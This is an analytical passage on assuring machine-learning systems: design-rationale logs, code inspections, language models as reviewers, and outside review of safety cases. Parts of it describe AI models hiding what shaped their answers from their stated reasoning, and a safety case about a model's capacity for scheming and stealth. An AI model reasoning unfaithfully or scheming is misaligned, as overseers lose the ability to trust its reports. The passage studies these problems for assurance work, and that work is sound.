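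Assumption (b) can be tested, but the test is slow. Training involves chance, so comparing one detector of each kind gives only weak evidence. If the detection rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, and a 1-point gap could easily be luck. With five runs of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to about 0.3 points, and a 1-point gap would be convincing. But the five runs from random weights would take 60 days on one machine, so the team may be tempted to leave (b) as an untested belief.

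Assumption (a) is only a belief, because nobody has said how much similarity is enough. An assessor can break it into answerable questions, such as how high the truck's camera was and how many stop signs were in its training images. If the truck drove mostly on motorways, those images may have contained hardly any stop signs.

Testing the detector can't show whether these were the team's real reasons. Perhaps the engineers chose YOLO because they had used it before and had a deadline. A good reason is still good if it wasn't the motive, but an unrecorded motive can stop applying without anyone revisiting the choice. If the deadline moves back by six months, nobody will know to look at the two-stage detector again.

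Questioning the entry has produced a list of defeaters, most of which take little effort to check. I think an entry is useful to an assessor mainly because it leads to such a list, and less because of the reassurance it gives.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty. Before selling a high-risk system, such as software that sorts job applicants, the provider must prepare technical documentation and then keep it up to date. Under Annex IV, the documentation must include "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made", what the system is designed to optimise for, and decisions about trade-offs between technical solutions. Annex XI has a similar requirement for general-purpose models, so the duty to record reasons also covers the generative models that AMLAS leaves out.

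Annex IV doesn't explicitly require a provider to record the alternatives it rejected, or a result that would make it reverse a choice. The people responsible must date and sign test reports, but not the reasons for design choices. A provider could write all its reasons in the week before launch and still supply what the annex lists. The duty to document reasons does at least give an assessor something to question.

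### Whether written reasons help

The best-known experiment is in Falessi, Cantone and Becker's *Documenting Design Decision Rationale to Improve Individual and Team Design Decision Making* (2006). Fifty master's students took over the design of an imaginary hospital system after its requirements had changed and its designers had left. Each student had to reconsider two decisions. For one they received the original reasons, with scores for how well each alternative met each goal, and for the other only the outcome. They made the correct choice 86 percent of the time with the reasons and 64 percent without. Teams of five, who settled sets of linked decisions together, got them right 67 percent of the time with the reasons and 11 percent without. The reasons made no significant difference to how long the decisions took.

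The effects are large, but the study was small. Nine teams remained in the analysis, and the team result compares six successes with one. The study also had no independent answer key. The researchers counted the most popular alternative as correct, after noting that they also judged it the most useful every time. A document that led more readers to the same answer would therefore raise the score, whether or not the answer was good.

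The experiment measured how well people could change a design they had inherited. This matters for safety because teams retrain models and replace cameras long after the original engineers have moved on. The experiment doesn't show that writing down their reasons led the original engineers to make better choices.

*Evaluating Design Rationale in Architecture* (De Jong, Van Der Werf and colleagues, 2019) addresses that question more directly. Ten experienced architects took part, and some were given a method for recording their reasons as they designed. Those architects produced better designs than the control group, and better reasons correlated strongly with better designs. Perhaps skilled architects are better at both, but that wouldn't matter to an assessor, because the correlation is enough to make good reasons a sign of a good design. However, the sample was small, and these architects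 had little to gain by faking their reasons.

*Applying Empirical Software Engineering to Software Architecture* (Falessi, Ali Babar and colleagues, 2010) explains why the evidence is so limited. Design quality is hard to measure without building the system, a professional review of one architecture takes around 50 staff days, and experienced architects are expensive to recruit. Researchers therefore often use students, even though studies of pair programming found different results for students and professionals. None of these experiments measured accidents or dangerous failures.

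Keeping a log takes a modest amount of time. In Falessi, Cantone and Becker's training sessions, an entry took an average of 17 minutes to write and 3 minutes to update after requirements changed, so writing 60 entries would take about 17 hours. *The value of design rationale information*, which reports two experiments with 75 master's students, suggests that teams could reduce this time further by documenting only the kinds of information that people need at least half of the time. That would cut the documentation roughly in half. I would be careful about applying this rule to safety, where an important assumption may go unread for ten years.

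Practitioners are less keen on logs than these figures might suggest. In *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) took two healthcare manufacturers through AMLAS in three one-hour workshops each. One makes a system that reads mammograms alongside a radiologist, and the other makes a system that predicts which patients are likely to need unplanned care. Neither used a development log as part of its safety process. Both mostly judged safety by performance figures, reasoning that a more accurate model is safer. But a model can be accurate overall and still perform poorly for some kinds of patient.

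The manufacturers thought AMLAS was workable, but they wanted software to fill in most of the logs. One pointed out that engineers want to deploy models and may see safety as extra work. It proposed that the project owner map out the process, and that engineers mark the stages that most influence performance and log every change to them. This is sensible, although the engineers should also mark the stages that affect the safety requirements. Software can easily record settings, data versions and test scores, but people will still have to write down the reasons for a choice, such as why an engineer rejected the two-stage detector, because software can't observe them. The review covers only two companies, and it was co-written by employees of both companies and one of the creators of AMLAS.

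### How a record can mislead

David Parnas and Paul Clements pointed out in *A Rational Design Process: How and Why to Fake It* (1986) that hardly anyone designs in the tidy order that a finished document suggests. They advised teams to write the documentation as if they had followed a rational process anyway, because such documentation is easier for readers to use. *Debunking the Myth that Upfront Requirements are Infeasible for Scientific Computing Software* (2019) defends the same advice and describes a project that followed it. The developers wrote requirements, went straight to coding, and then returned to refine the requirements and start the design documents.

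Parnas and Clements also wanted teams to record the alternatives they had rejected and why, so they weren't recommending deception. But a reader can't easily tell a tidied account of real reasoning from reasons made up afterwards. The simplest solution is to keep both a clean document for people who need to understand the design and the original log for people who need to judge it.

Even reasons that engineers write down when they make a choice can be one-sided. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to discount the rest. A team that likes YOLO will find plenty of papers in which YOLO worked and may never search for the ones in which it failed. The same bias can affect a whole safety case, as it did for Britain's Nimrod patrol aircraft, where the people preparing the case already assumed the aircraft was safe.

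Enni and Assent give an example of a belief that needed testing. Developers often justified using convolutional networks, the standard type for images, by saying that these networks build up complex shapes from simple ones. Experiments then showed that networks trained on a popular image collection relied heavily on texture. A team that had written down its belief about shapes would know to test its network on stop signs that are dirty or covered in stickers, because these keep their usual shape but have a different texture.

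The reasons engineers write down also depend on what they have recently read. *Incorporating Failure Knowledge into Design Decisions for IoT Systems* (2022) describes an experiment in which novices designed networked devices. How far their written reasons considered safety depended on whether they had read stories of failed designs. One participant justified redundancy by referring to a plane crash, while a participant in another group kept to the guidelines provided and didn't consider safety at all. Giving engineers an accident report before they write an entry would be easy to try.

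Teams also copy assumptions from systems where they were true. Enni and Assent's example of an object detector includes mirror images in the training data, because a mirrored cat is still a cat. If the sign team copies this step and its justification, it will train the detector on mirrored "turn left" signs that now show "turn right" but are still labelled "turn left". Boeing's 737 MAX also relied on an established assumption, about how quickly pilots would respond to a fault.

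The record of a design decision often omits an earlier decision that it depends on. Sandulu, Mesabah and Vollmer (2026), in *Premise Recovery in Software Design*, looked for pairs of decisions where reversing the earlier one would force a review of the later one. In a British government publishing system, for example, the decision to store every revision of a document in the application's database presupposed an earlier decision to have a local database, but the later record didn't mention the earlier decision. Of 58 such dependencies, 16 were missing from the text. Two language models did the labelling, and a person who checked 32 of the labels agreed with 30.

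Matching words between records found only 2 of the 16 unwritten dependencies. An open-weight language model, Qwen3.8-27B, found about 15 when it reasoned before answering, though 38 percent of all its suggestions were wrong. The suggestions are still useful to an assessor, since dismissing a wrong one takes a minute. It isn't clear how much harm unwritten dependencies do in practice. Sandulu and colleagues found only two or three cases in which a team had reversed a decision but kept another that depended on it, but they searched for unwritten dependents in fewer than half of the reversals.

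Alternatives often go unrecorded because people discuss them aloud. A practitioner interviewed for *Impact of requirements volatility on software architecture* (2019) said that decisions are made in corridor discussions and entered in the team's tracking software later, but "we don't really document the why, we document the what". Someone who fills in the field for alternatives later may be tempted to add options that nobody would have chosen. An assessor can ask how the team checked whether an alternative would work. For the two-stage detector, there should be a speed trial. If the team has no such evidence for any alternative, it probably never considered one seriously.

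### Reasons written by language models

A language model can now write a justification for any decision, including one it had no part in. In *Using LLMs in Generating Design Rationale for Software Architecture Decisions*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how well five models do this. They collected 100 real software decisions from online forums, each with reasons from human experts, and gave the models the problem and the decision without the reasons. They tried a plain prompt, a prompt with reasoning steps, and a group of cooperating agents.

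| | Plain prompt | Reasoning steps | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the experts' reasons that the models also gave (recall) | 0.627 | 0.684 | 0.715 |
| Share of the models' reasons that matched an expert's (precision) | 0.278 | 0.237 | 0.267 |
| Combined score (F1) | 0.381 | 0.351 | 0.389 |
| Misleading reasons | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.6% |

The low precision makes the models look worse than they were. The experts gave about two reasons per decision and the models gave between four and six, so most of the models' reasons could not have matched. When the researchers judged the extra reasons, they rated most of them correct and helpful. Together with the reasons that matched an expert's, these made up 92 to 94 percent of the models' reasons. The models were also old, and current models would very likely do better. The best known was a version of GPT-4 from June 2023.

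The models reconstructed around two thirds of the experts' reasons from the decision alone. This helps a team that wants to understand an old system, but it is a problem for an assessor, because an entry that contains only reasons a model could reconstruct is almost no evidence that anybody thought about the choice.

The models were worse at discussing the weaknesses of a decision. With the plain prompt, only 16 percent of their justifications discussed any. One justification for running parts of a program as separate processes cited efficiency but left out the overhead of passing data between them. Better prompts largely fix this, since the prompt with reasoning steps made the models cover disadvantages too. The models also lacked knowledge of the particular project. When experts explained why they had chosen Debian, they included the time that developers would lose in moving from other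 versions of Linux, whereas the models' justifications typically didn't draw on such experience. This is harder to fix without access to the project's records.

An assessor can give a model only the decision, ask it to justify the choice, and cross out everything in the team's entry that the model also produced. In the sample entry, YOLO's speed and its record in autonomous driving would be crossed out. The 9 frames a second, the truck's weights and the reversal threshold would probably remain, and the assessor should check these. A developer could still give a model the project files and have it invent convincing details, but invented trials would have no working data files unless someone forged those too.

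Models can also help to keep an honest log. *GADR* (2026) describes a system that drafts decision records from meeting transcripts, which would capture some of the informal discussion. In trials with five groups of students, the system sometimes recorded tentative discussion as accepted decisions, left out detailed concerns and added unsupported details. These errors are serious in a safety record, because an assessor would draw very different conclusions from "we might try the truck's weights" and "we decided that the truck's weights are suitable". So someone who was at the meeting has to correct the draft.

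When an AI system makes the design choice itself, even a record made at the time may be unreliable. *AssumptionMiner* (2026) presents a tool that records assumptions while a language model writes code, including routine choices too numerous to document by hand. This avoids relying on records written afterwards, but *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which models used hidden hints to reach an answer and did not mention them in their stated reasoning. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) distinguishes a reason that readers find plausible from one that is faithful to what produced the decision. Human designers can also mistake a plausible reason for the real one, so in both cases it is safer to test whether the stated reason is true than to ask whether it led to the decision.

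### Signs that a record was made at the time

Engineers can set the date on a log entry to whatever they like, even in most version-control software, so the date alone doesn't show when the entry was written. A developer can make backdating much harder by sending an outside party a cryptographic fingerprint of the log every week. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the log's contents, but any later change to old entries would produce a different fingerprint.

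Without fingerprints, an assessor can look for knowledge that the author couldn't have had on the entry's date. If an entry dated March describes how well YOLO copes with the fog in verification tests that took place in June, someone wrote or edited it later. Real entries also contain expectations that turned out to be wrong, such as an estimate of 3 days for training that took 8.

To check whether a team logged its design choices as it made them, an assessor can pick ten settings from the final configuration, such as the image width of 640 pixels, and look for the log entry that explains each one. Any log will be missing some. But if all the major choices have polished entries and none of the minor ones has any, the team probably wrote the log at the end. Someone writing for an auditor will cover the choices auditors ask about, such as the type of model, and is likely to forget the dull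 ones.

The assessor should also ask to see the choices the team reversed. Suppose the log contains 60 choices, each with an independent 5 percent chance of being wrong. The chance that all 60 were right is 0.95⁶⁰, or less than 5 percent. A team with no reversals may have been lucky, but more likely it left out its mistakes or never checked for them.

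## Review by colleagues inside the developing organisation

An engineer who overlooked a problem when making a design choice will probably overlook it again when rereading the development log. A colleague may notice it, and a colleague's review is quicker to arrange than an outside assessor's. But colleagues often share the engineer's training, manager and deadline, so the value of their approval depends heavily on how they carry out the review.

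### From a quick look to a separate safety team

The lightest form is code review, in which colleagues comment on an engineer's change before it enters the product. On Google's Chrome browser, a reviewer either proposes improvements or approves the change by replying "lgtm", short for "looks good to me". The review software keeps the comments, the revised versions and the approver's name. *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues, 2014) mentions complaints from Microsoft developers that such reviews often deal with minor logic errors rather than deeper design problems. The records can be incomplete too. McIntosh and colleagues had to drop Android from their study because they could link only 2 percent of its changes to a review.

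In a design review meeting, the designer presents a whole design and colleagues question it. They can catch a wrong approach that nobody would notice in a single change. But the designer usually decides what to show, and the record may be no more than slides and minutes. *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, IBM, 1976) describes a common version called a walk-through. The person whose work is under review runs it, the participants have no fixed roles, and nobody is assigned to check the fixes afterwards.

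Fagan's alternative is the formal inspection, in which the work must meet entry criteria before the inspection starts and exit criteria before it counts as finished. For example, code must compile cleanly before a team will inspect it. The team normally has four members: the designer, the programmer who writes the code, a tester, and a trained moderator, preferably from an unrelated project. After an overview, each member studies the material alone, using a checklist of common errors. The team then meets, and one member, usually the programmer, paraphrases the design aloud, covering every branch of its logic. The others look for errors but don't try to fix them. The moderator notes the type and severity of each error, issues a report within a day, and later checks that the author has resolved every item. If the fixes changed more than 5 percent of the material, the team inspects all of it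 again.

Fagan limits inspection meetings to two hours, because teams find fewer errors after that. He also says managers should never use the results to judge programmers' performance. This matters to an assessor because engineers who are punished for long error lists will report fewer errors.

An inspection is only partly independent, because two of the four people at it produced the work. A separate safety team is more independent. NASA has a programme for independent verification and validation, which checks the software on its most prominent missions. *IV&V Assurance Case Design for Artemis II*, by Whitman, Amoroso and colleagues, describes the programme as technically, managerially and financially independent. It reports to NASA's safety office, and it designed its own assurance case for Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon. Few AI developers have a comparable programme, but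 a smaller company can make sure that the manager responsible for the launch date doesn't control the safety reviewers' pay or budget.

### Turning a review into evidence

A note reading "reviewed, no major issues" gives an assessor little to use, because it could accompany almost any design. To produce useful evidence, the team should start by choosing reviewers according to the hazards. For the road-sign detector, an engineer who works on the brakes will know how late the car can detect a sign without overshooting the junction. Someone who works on the car's planning software will know how that software responds when the detector reports a sign that isn't there. A third specialist in computer vision would probably add less than either.

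The reviewers need the safety requirements and the raw results as well as the summary. For the detector that meets its specification but never finds 50 of the 1,000 stop signs, the summary would show only "95 percent, requirement met". A reviewer with the frame-by-frame results can group them by sign and, in a few minutes, find the 50 that the detector always misses.

Reviewers should also work separately before they meet. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) compares earlier estimates of the share of defects first found at the meeting. One estimate was about 25 percent, but a study of 50 industrial design inspections put it at about 5 percent. An experiment with graduate students gave a similarly low figure and showed that meetings also lose defects, because people notice them while preparing and then don't mention them. If every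 reviewer hands in a written list beforehand, the team keeps those findings.

The team should then log every finding, including the ones it rejects, and someone other than the person who made the fix should check that it worked. An invented extract for the sign detector might look like this:

| Finding | Response | Check by a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The detector never finds 50 of the 1,000 stop signs. | Added a limit on misses for each sign. Collected new training images of similar signs and retrained. | Sorted the results on fresh test images by sign. Closed. |
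| Labellers marked hand-held stop boards at road works as background. | Corrected 412 images. | Labelled 100 of them again without seeing the corrections. Closed. |
| The detector reports a phantom sign about every four seconds. | Rejected: the planning software ignores any sign that lasts fewer than five frames. | Played back the phantoms. Two lasted longer than five frames. Reopened. |

The last row shows why the log should include rejected findings. The team's answer was reasonable, but it relied on the assumption that phantoms are brief, which nobody had checked.

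Closing a finding is harder for a learned component than for ordinary code. Fagan's 5 percent rule depends on a small fix leaving most of the program unchanged, but retraining can change nearly every weight in a network. The first fix in the table could make the detector miss signs it used to find, so the team has to rerun every test, including those the detector has already passed.

### What to review besides the code

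NASA requires its software projects to review requirements, plans and test procedures as well as code. A learned component may have only a few hundred lines of code around a third-party library, and most of the decisions that affect its safety are made outside that code. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for the nuclear regulator by the British safety consultancy Adelard, treats requirements, data, training, testing and version control as separate matters. Reviewers of the sign detector could ask the following questions.

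- Data requirements: do they name the conditions the car will meet, such as fog, night and partly hidden signs? Adelard's report says the training data should match the intended use in the types of case and in how common each type is.
- Labels: if reviewers label a random sample again without seeing the original labels, how often do they disagree? By the rule used earlier for failure-free testing, 300 labels without an error would show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent are wrong.
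- Training choices: why did the team shrink the images or stop training when it did, and how many candidates did it discard?
- Metrics: does the score get worse when the hazard gets worse? An average over frames may not.
- Thresholds: who chose the confidence level at which the detector reports a sign, and had they already seen the final test results? A higher threshold produces fewer phantoms but more missed signs.
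- Versions: are the weights in the car the ones the team tested?

The data requirements are a sensible place to begin. *An analysis of defect densities found during software inspections* covers 203 inspections at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where reviewers found a significantly higher density of defects in requirements than in later stages. Those inspections were of conventional software, but a mistake in a data requirement also takes a lot of work to fix late, since the team may have to collect images, label them and train the model again.

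### How many faults reviewers find

The best-known measurements concern conventional software written by people, and some are fifty years old. Fagan reports on a program of 4,439 statements that two programmers wrote for an insurance company in 1975. Inspections found 38 errors per thousand statements, and unit tests found another 8. Acceptance tests and six months of use found none, so the inspections had caught 82 percent of the known errors. In a piece of systems software, inspections caught about two thirds of the known errors. In another comparison, later testing found 38 percent fewer errors per thousand lines in inspected code than in code reviewed by walk-through.

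These results are impressive, but they come from a few early projects that used the method, as reported by its inventor. The percentages also leave out errors that nobody found. In *A History of Software Inspections* (2002), Fagan writes that organisations often carry out inspections poorly and get much less from them than they could.

In a more careful test, Porter and colleagues studied 88 inspections that professional developers at Lucent carried out over 18 months on a compiler they were building for a telephone switching system. The researchers randomly assigned one, two or four reviewers to each team, and one or two teams to each piece of code. Neither the number of reviewers nor the number of teams made a significant difference to how many defects the inspections found per thousand lines, though some arrangements took much longer. Because the 88 inspections were spread over several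 arrangements, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The researchers also drew the reviewers at random from 11 developers with similar backgrounds. The result is therefore a reason not to add a fourth reviewer who resembles the other three, but it provides little evidence about adding one with different expertise.

McIntosh and colleagues counted the defects fixed in each component of three open-source projects within six months of release, allowing for other factors such as the component's size and earlier defects. Components where only a small share of changes had been reviewed had up to two more defects, but this link was significant in only two of the four releases studied. Participation in reviews seemed to matter more. Among components where every change had been reviewed, those with more undiscussed changes had more defects in all three releases that had enough data. In one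 release of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, the statistical model predicted five extra defects in components where at least 84 percent of the changes had been approved only by the people who wrote them. In *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices*, McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues (2015) later added reviewers' expertise to the analysis and reported that it was also significantly linked to defects.

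Their published counts also give a likelihood ratio for full review coverage. In Qt 5.0.0, reviewers had covered every change in 979 of the 1,085 components without later defects (90 percent) and in 222 of the 254 components with them (87 percent). The ratio is 1.03, so full coverage was almost no evidence that a component was free of defects. In Qt 5.1.0 the figures were 91 and 70 percent, which gives a ratio of 1.3. Oddly, in the statistical models, coverage was significantly linked to defects in 5.0.0, where the ratio is weaker, but not in 5.1.0.

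In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) repeated the analysis on the same Qt data, extended it to Chrome, and found that the inconsistency was wider. The apparent effect of review changed from release to release and depended heavily on which variables the models included. Models without review measures fitted the data as well or better. Further analysis suggested an indirect link, in which files with a history of defects also tend to receive changes that nobody discusses. They discussed the results with McIntosh, who thought review measures were unlikely to explain more than traditional measures.

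These studies support giving little weight to the mere fact that a review took place, though review may still be useful. The counts leave out errors that reviewers caught before release, and Qt reviewed nearly everything, so the studies can't show what would have happened without review.

It is also unclear how far the older detection rates apply to code written by language models. Adelard's report predicts that bought-in products will contain more and more of it, so a developer may depend on such code without knowing. Inspection is also too slow to keep up with a model. Fagan's teams prepared at about 125 lines of code an hour and inspected about 150. At those rates, 10,000 lines that a model wrote in a day would take four people 80 hours each to prepare and then about 67 hours of meetings. With Fagan's limit of two two-hour sessions a day, the meetings alone would last more than three working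 weeks. An inspection also relies on a programmer who can explain the code. The engineer who asked for the code can take that role, and any passage the engineer can't explain needs attention.

### Estimating what two reviewers missed

If two people review the same material separately, the overlap between the faults they find gives a rough estimate of how many they both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations.

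Suppose reviewer A finds 12 faults, reviewer B finds 10, and 6 faults are on both lists. A found 6 of B's 10, or 60 percent. If A is equally good at finding the faults B missed, then A's 12 faults are 60 percent of the total, which is therefore 20. As a formula:

estimated total = A's faults × B's faults ÷ shared faults = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

The two lists contain 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different faults, so about 4 remain unfound. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the overlap. With 5 shared faults instead of 6, the estimated total would be 24 and about 7 would remain. With 7, the estimated total would be about 17 and about 2 would remain.

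The method assumes that both reviewers examined the same version, that the items on their lists are real faults, and that someone has matched the duplicates correctly. It also assumes that one reviewer finding a fault doesn't change the chance that the other finds it. This last assumption is usually false, because some faults are easier to spot than others. For example, a design might have 10 easy faults, which each reviewer has a 90 percent chance of finding, and 10 hard ones, which each has a 20 percent chance of finding. On average, each reviewer finds 11 faults, and 8.5 of these appear on both lists. The formula then estimates a total of about 14 faults, with fewer than 1 still to be found, when there are actually between 6 and 7.

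Shared blind spots are worse. If neither reviewer in the first example had access to the training data, and the data contained another 10 faults, their lists would not change. The estimate would still be 4 remaining faults, but the true number would be 14.

The estimate can also be too high, because reviewers who look for different things find few of the same faults. If they find none in common, the formula divides by zero. Porter and colleagues tried methods of this kind and abandoned them because their inspectors often found completely different defects. A team that chooses its reviewers by hazard will have the same problem, so it should apply the formula only to a part of the design that two people reviewed with the same instructions. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking for faults, but shared blind spots are so common that a team shouldn't stop just because the estimate is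 low.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read a long safety case in minutes, so it is attractive as an extra reviewer. Most early experiments had models propose defeaters. *CoDefeater* (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on arguments whose defeaters people had already listed. The model fully matched more than half of them and missed fewer than 15 percent, though it was weaker on challenges to unstated assumptions. *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) reports a trial in which eight practitioners used a model while developing safety cases and adopted about 32 percent of its suggestions. In a separate assessment of 171 suggestions, only about 5 percent had problems that could not be fixed, such as irrelevance or incoherence. The people and the model each found defeaters that the other had missed.

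Viger argues that asking a model for defeaters is fairly safe, because a model that invents a problem creates false doubt rather than false confidence. This is true of each suggestion, but a team could still become overconfident if the model lists only a few defeaters.

Reviewing a whole argument is more demanding. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review four assurance cases under various instructions, producing 960 reviews. One case, for a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers, included an unsupported claim that the developers had dealt with overinfusion. DeepSeek-R1 flagged this and suggested suitable evidence, such as pump test results. Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged it too, but also wrongly flagged a claim about underinfusion as unsupported, apparently because the two claims had the same label. All four models missed some unsupported claims.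 They also criticised the absence of supporting documents that they hadn't been given, much as a human reviewer might.

The models gave the cases similar scores on average, but their agreement on individual cases was close to chance. A developer who tried several models could therefore keep the most favourable verdict. Yu and colleagues had no answer key, and one person rated all the reviews. The models date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and current ones would very likely do better.

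Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 works for NASA and concluded that none had shown that LLMs were effective. Many of the test arguments were small published examples that might have been in the models' training data. They also point out that supervising a model is a different task from reviewing an argument, and that nobody knew how well people supervise models. They suggest a cheaper alternative, a checklist of common defeaters for human reviewers. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) would be a good starting point for one.

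Their doubts about the evidence were justified, but models have improved a great deal since then. *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* (Mohnblatt, 2026) describes how a model acting as a hostile reviewer found a bug in a cryptography paper that human readers had missed. A safety team can't infer from one success how often the model misses faults, but it can measure this by planting known faults in a copy of its own safety case and counting how many the model finds. Planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

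Another risk is that models from the same family both write and review the design. *Culture Clashes* (2026) notes that engineers can now use language models for almost all tasks in building safety-critical systems, so this can easily happen without anyone planning it. If a model shrinks camera images to 640 pixels because that is common practice, another copy may well approve the choice for the same reason.

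A clean report can be much weaker evidence when the reviewer is a model from the same family as the one that wrote the design. In the invented figures used earlier, reviewers passed 70 percent of sound designs and 20 percent of unsound ones, a ratio of 3.5. Suppose a same-family model also passes 70 percent of sound designs and 20 percent of unsound designs whose fault is a slip, but passes 80 percent of those whose fault comes from a belief it shares with the model that wrote them. If the unsound designs are split evenly between the two kinds of fault, it passes 50 percent of them overall. The ratio falls to 1.4, and a clean report raises the probability that the design is sound from 50 percent to only 58 percent.

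Running the same model twice doesn't solve this. If the two runs find 12 and 11 faults and share all 11, the two-reviewer formula estimates a total of 12, with none left to find, however many faults the model can't detect. Using different models should help. Over three months of code reviews at one organisation, Stone (2026), in *A Single LLM Is an Incomplete Code Reviewer*, found that models from several families together caught defects that any one of them missed. Stone treats the result as evidence of the direction of the effect, not as a general measurement. But models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so a developer still needs a person to check the points on which they all agree, starting with those that affect the worst hazards.

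## Review of the safety argument by outsiders

Colleagues who review a design often share the assumptions that led to its faults, and so do copies of the same language model. People from outside the company are less likely to share those assumptions, and they have less to lose by saying the design is bad. Their opinion is more useful to a hospital or a regulator, which otherwise must rely on the developer's claims. Brundage (2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains.

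The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier AI developers, says more cautiously that outside assessments may help to confirm safety claims, make the methods more independent and add expertise. Whether a review does any of this depends on the conditions the reviewers worked under.

### The conditions for a useful review

Reviewers need to be able to give an unfavorable review without losing income. The invented reviewers from earlier pass 70 percent of sound designs and 20 percent of unsound ones. If they hope for more work from the developer and pass half of the designs they would otherwise have failed, those rates rise to 85 percent and 60 percent, and the likelihood ratio of their approval drops from 3.5 to 1.4. Unpaid reviewers can feel the same pressure if the developer chose them and can decline to invite them back.

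Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the condition that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates frontier models, comes close to meeting this condition. It relies on donations and promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it can't remove, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

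Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The point about authority is hard to answer, because METR works at Anthropic by invitation. The ties are a good reason to look closely at what METR publishes, some of which is critical of Anthropic.

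A proposal in Tech Policy Press would have frontier companies pay into a common fund for assessments. No single company could then cut off a reviewer's income, but the industry would still be paying. Somebody independent would also have to choose the reviewers.

Suppose a developer can block publication and blocks every critical report. A clean report that does appear is as informative as it would have been otherwise, because the reviewers were just as strict. But if reviewers criticize 30 of 100 sound designs and 80 of 100 unsound ones, those 110 designs get no published report. Someone who knows that a review took place should treat the missing report as a warning, since only 27 percent of those designs are sound. Someone who never heard of the review won't notice that a report is missing. Reviewers whose reports can be blocked should therefore at least announce the review before they start.

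Reviewers also need competence, time and access, and how much of each they need depends on whether they plan to read the developer's documents or test the system.

### Reading the documents and repeating the tests

A reviewer who only reads the documents can find gaps in the reasoning but has to trust the reported results. Rerunning the developer's tests will reveal mistakes in those results. But if the test data don't resemble the real world, a rerun will reproduce the misleading score, and the reviewer will need new data to find the problem.

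The Epic Sepsis Model is a well-known but old example. It is part of the hospital records software made by the American company Epic, and scores patients on their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted it. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

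Outside testing of Epic's sepsis model produced results that nobody could have learned from Epic's documentation. Wong, Otles and colleagues (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, catching 843 of the 2,552 that involved sepsis and missing the other 1,709. An alert was therefore about 1.9 times as likely for a patient with sepsis as for one without, and it raised the probability of sepsis from 7 percent to only 12 percent.

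Epic disputed the findings. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and started advising hospitals to train it on their own data before using it. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), also at Michigan, helped explain how the model could do well in one test and poorly in another. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, they measured an area under the curve of 0.87 when they counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.53 when they counted only predictions from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. An order for a blood culture suggests that the doctor already suspects an infection, so much of the model's apparent skill may have come from what the doctors already knew.

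Both studies came from one hospital, and other hospitals may have had better results. Michigan could test the model without Epic's permission because it already had the software and the patient records, whereas an outsider needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased frontier model.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

Outsiders can still learn a lot about a safety argument just by reading it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six people with backgrounds in safety assurance, AI governance and machine learning examined the published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each spent about one day a week on the review for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. Google DeepMind clarified the safety case's top claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise, the reviewers worked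 from public documents.

DeepMind's argument has two parts. The first is that a model would need both expert-level stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm. The second, based on tests, is that Gemini lacks at least one of these.

The reviewers started by reading the case separately and writing down their doubts, so that nobody's opinion would steer the others. They then worked through these steps:

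- They checked what the case covered, which decision it supported and whether its structure was logically valid.
- They drew up their own model of the system and their own list of ways it could cause severe harm.
- Two of them took one branch each, listed the defeaters for every step, and then criticised each other's lists.
- They looked for counter-examples to the main premises and read the sources that DeepMind cited for them.
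- They weighed the test results as evidence for the claims.
- They wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

Team members, especially the most experienced, raised many of the main concerns when they first read the argument on their own. In the later steps, the team mostly turned those doubts into specific objections. At the end, the team went back to its first list and found a few good points that nobody had followed up, such as one about the assumption that a model either can scheme or can't, with nothing in between. Any review team could repeat this last check with very little effort.

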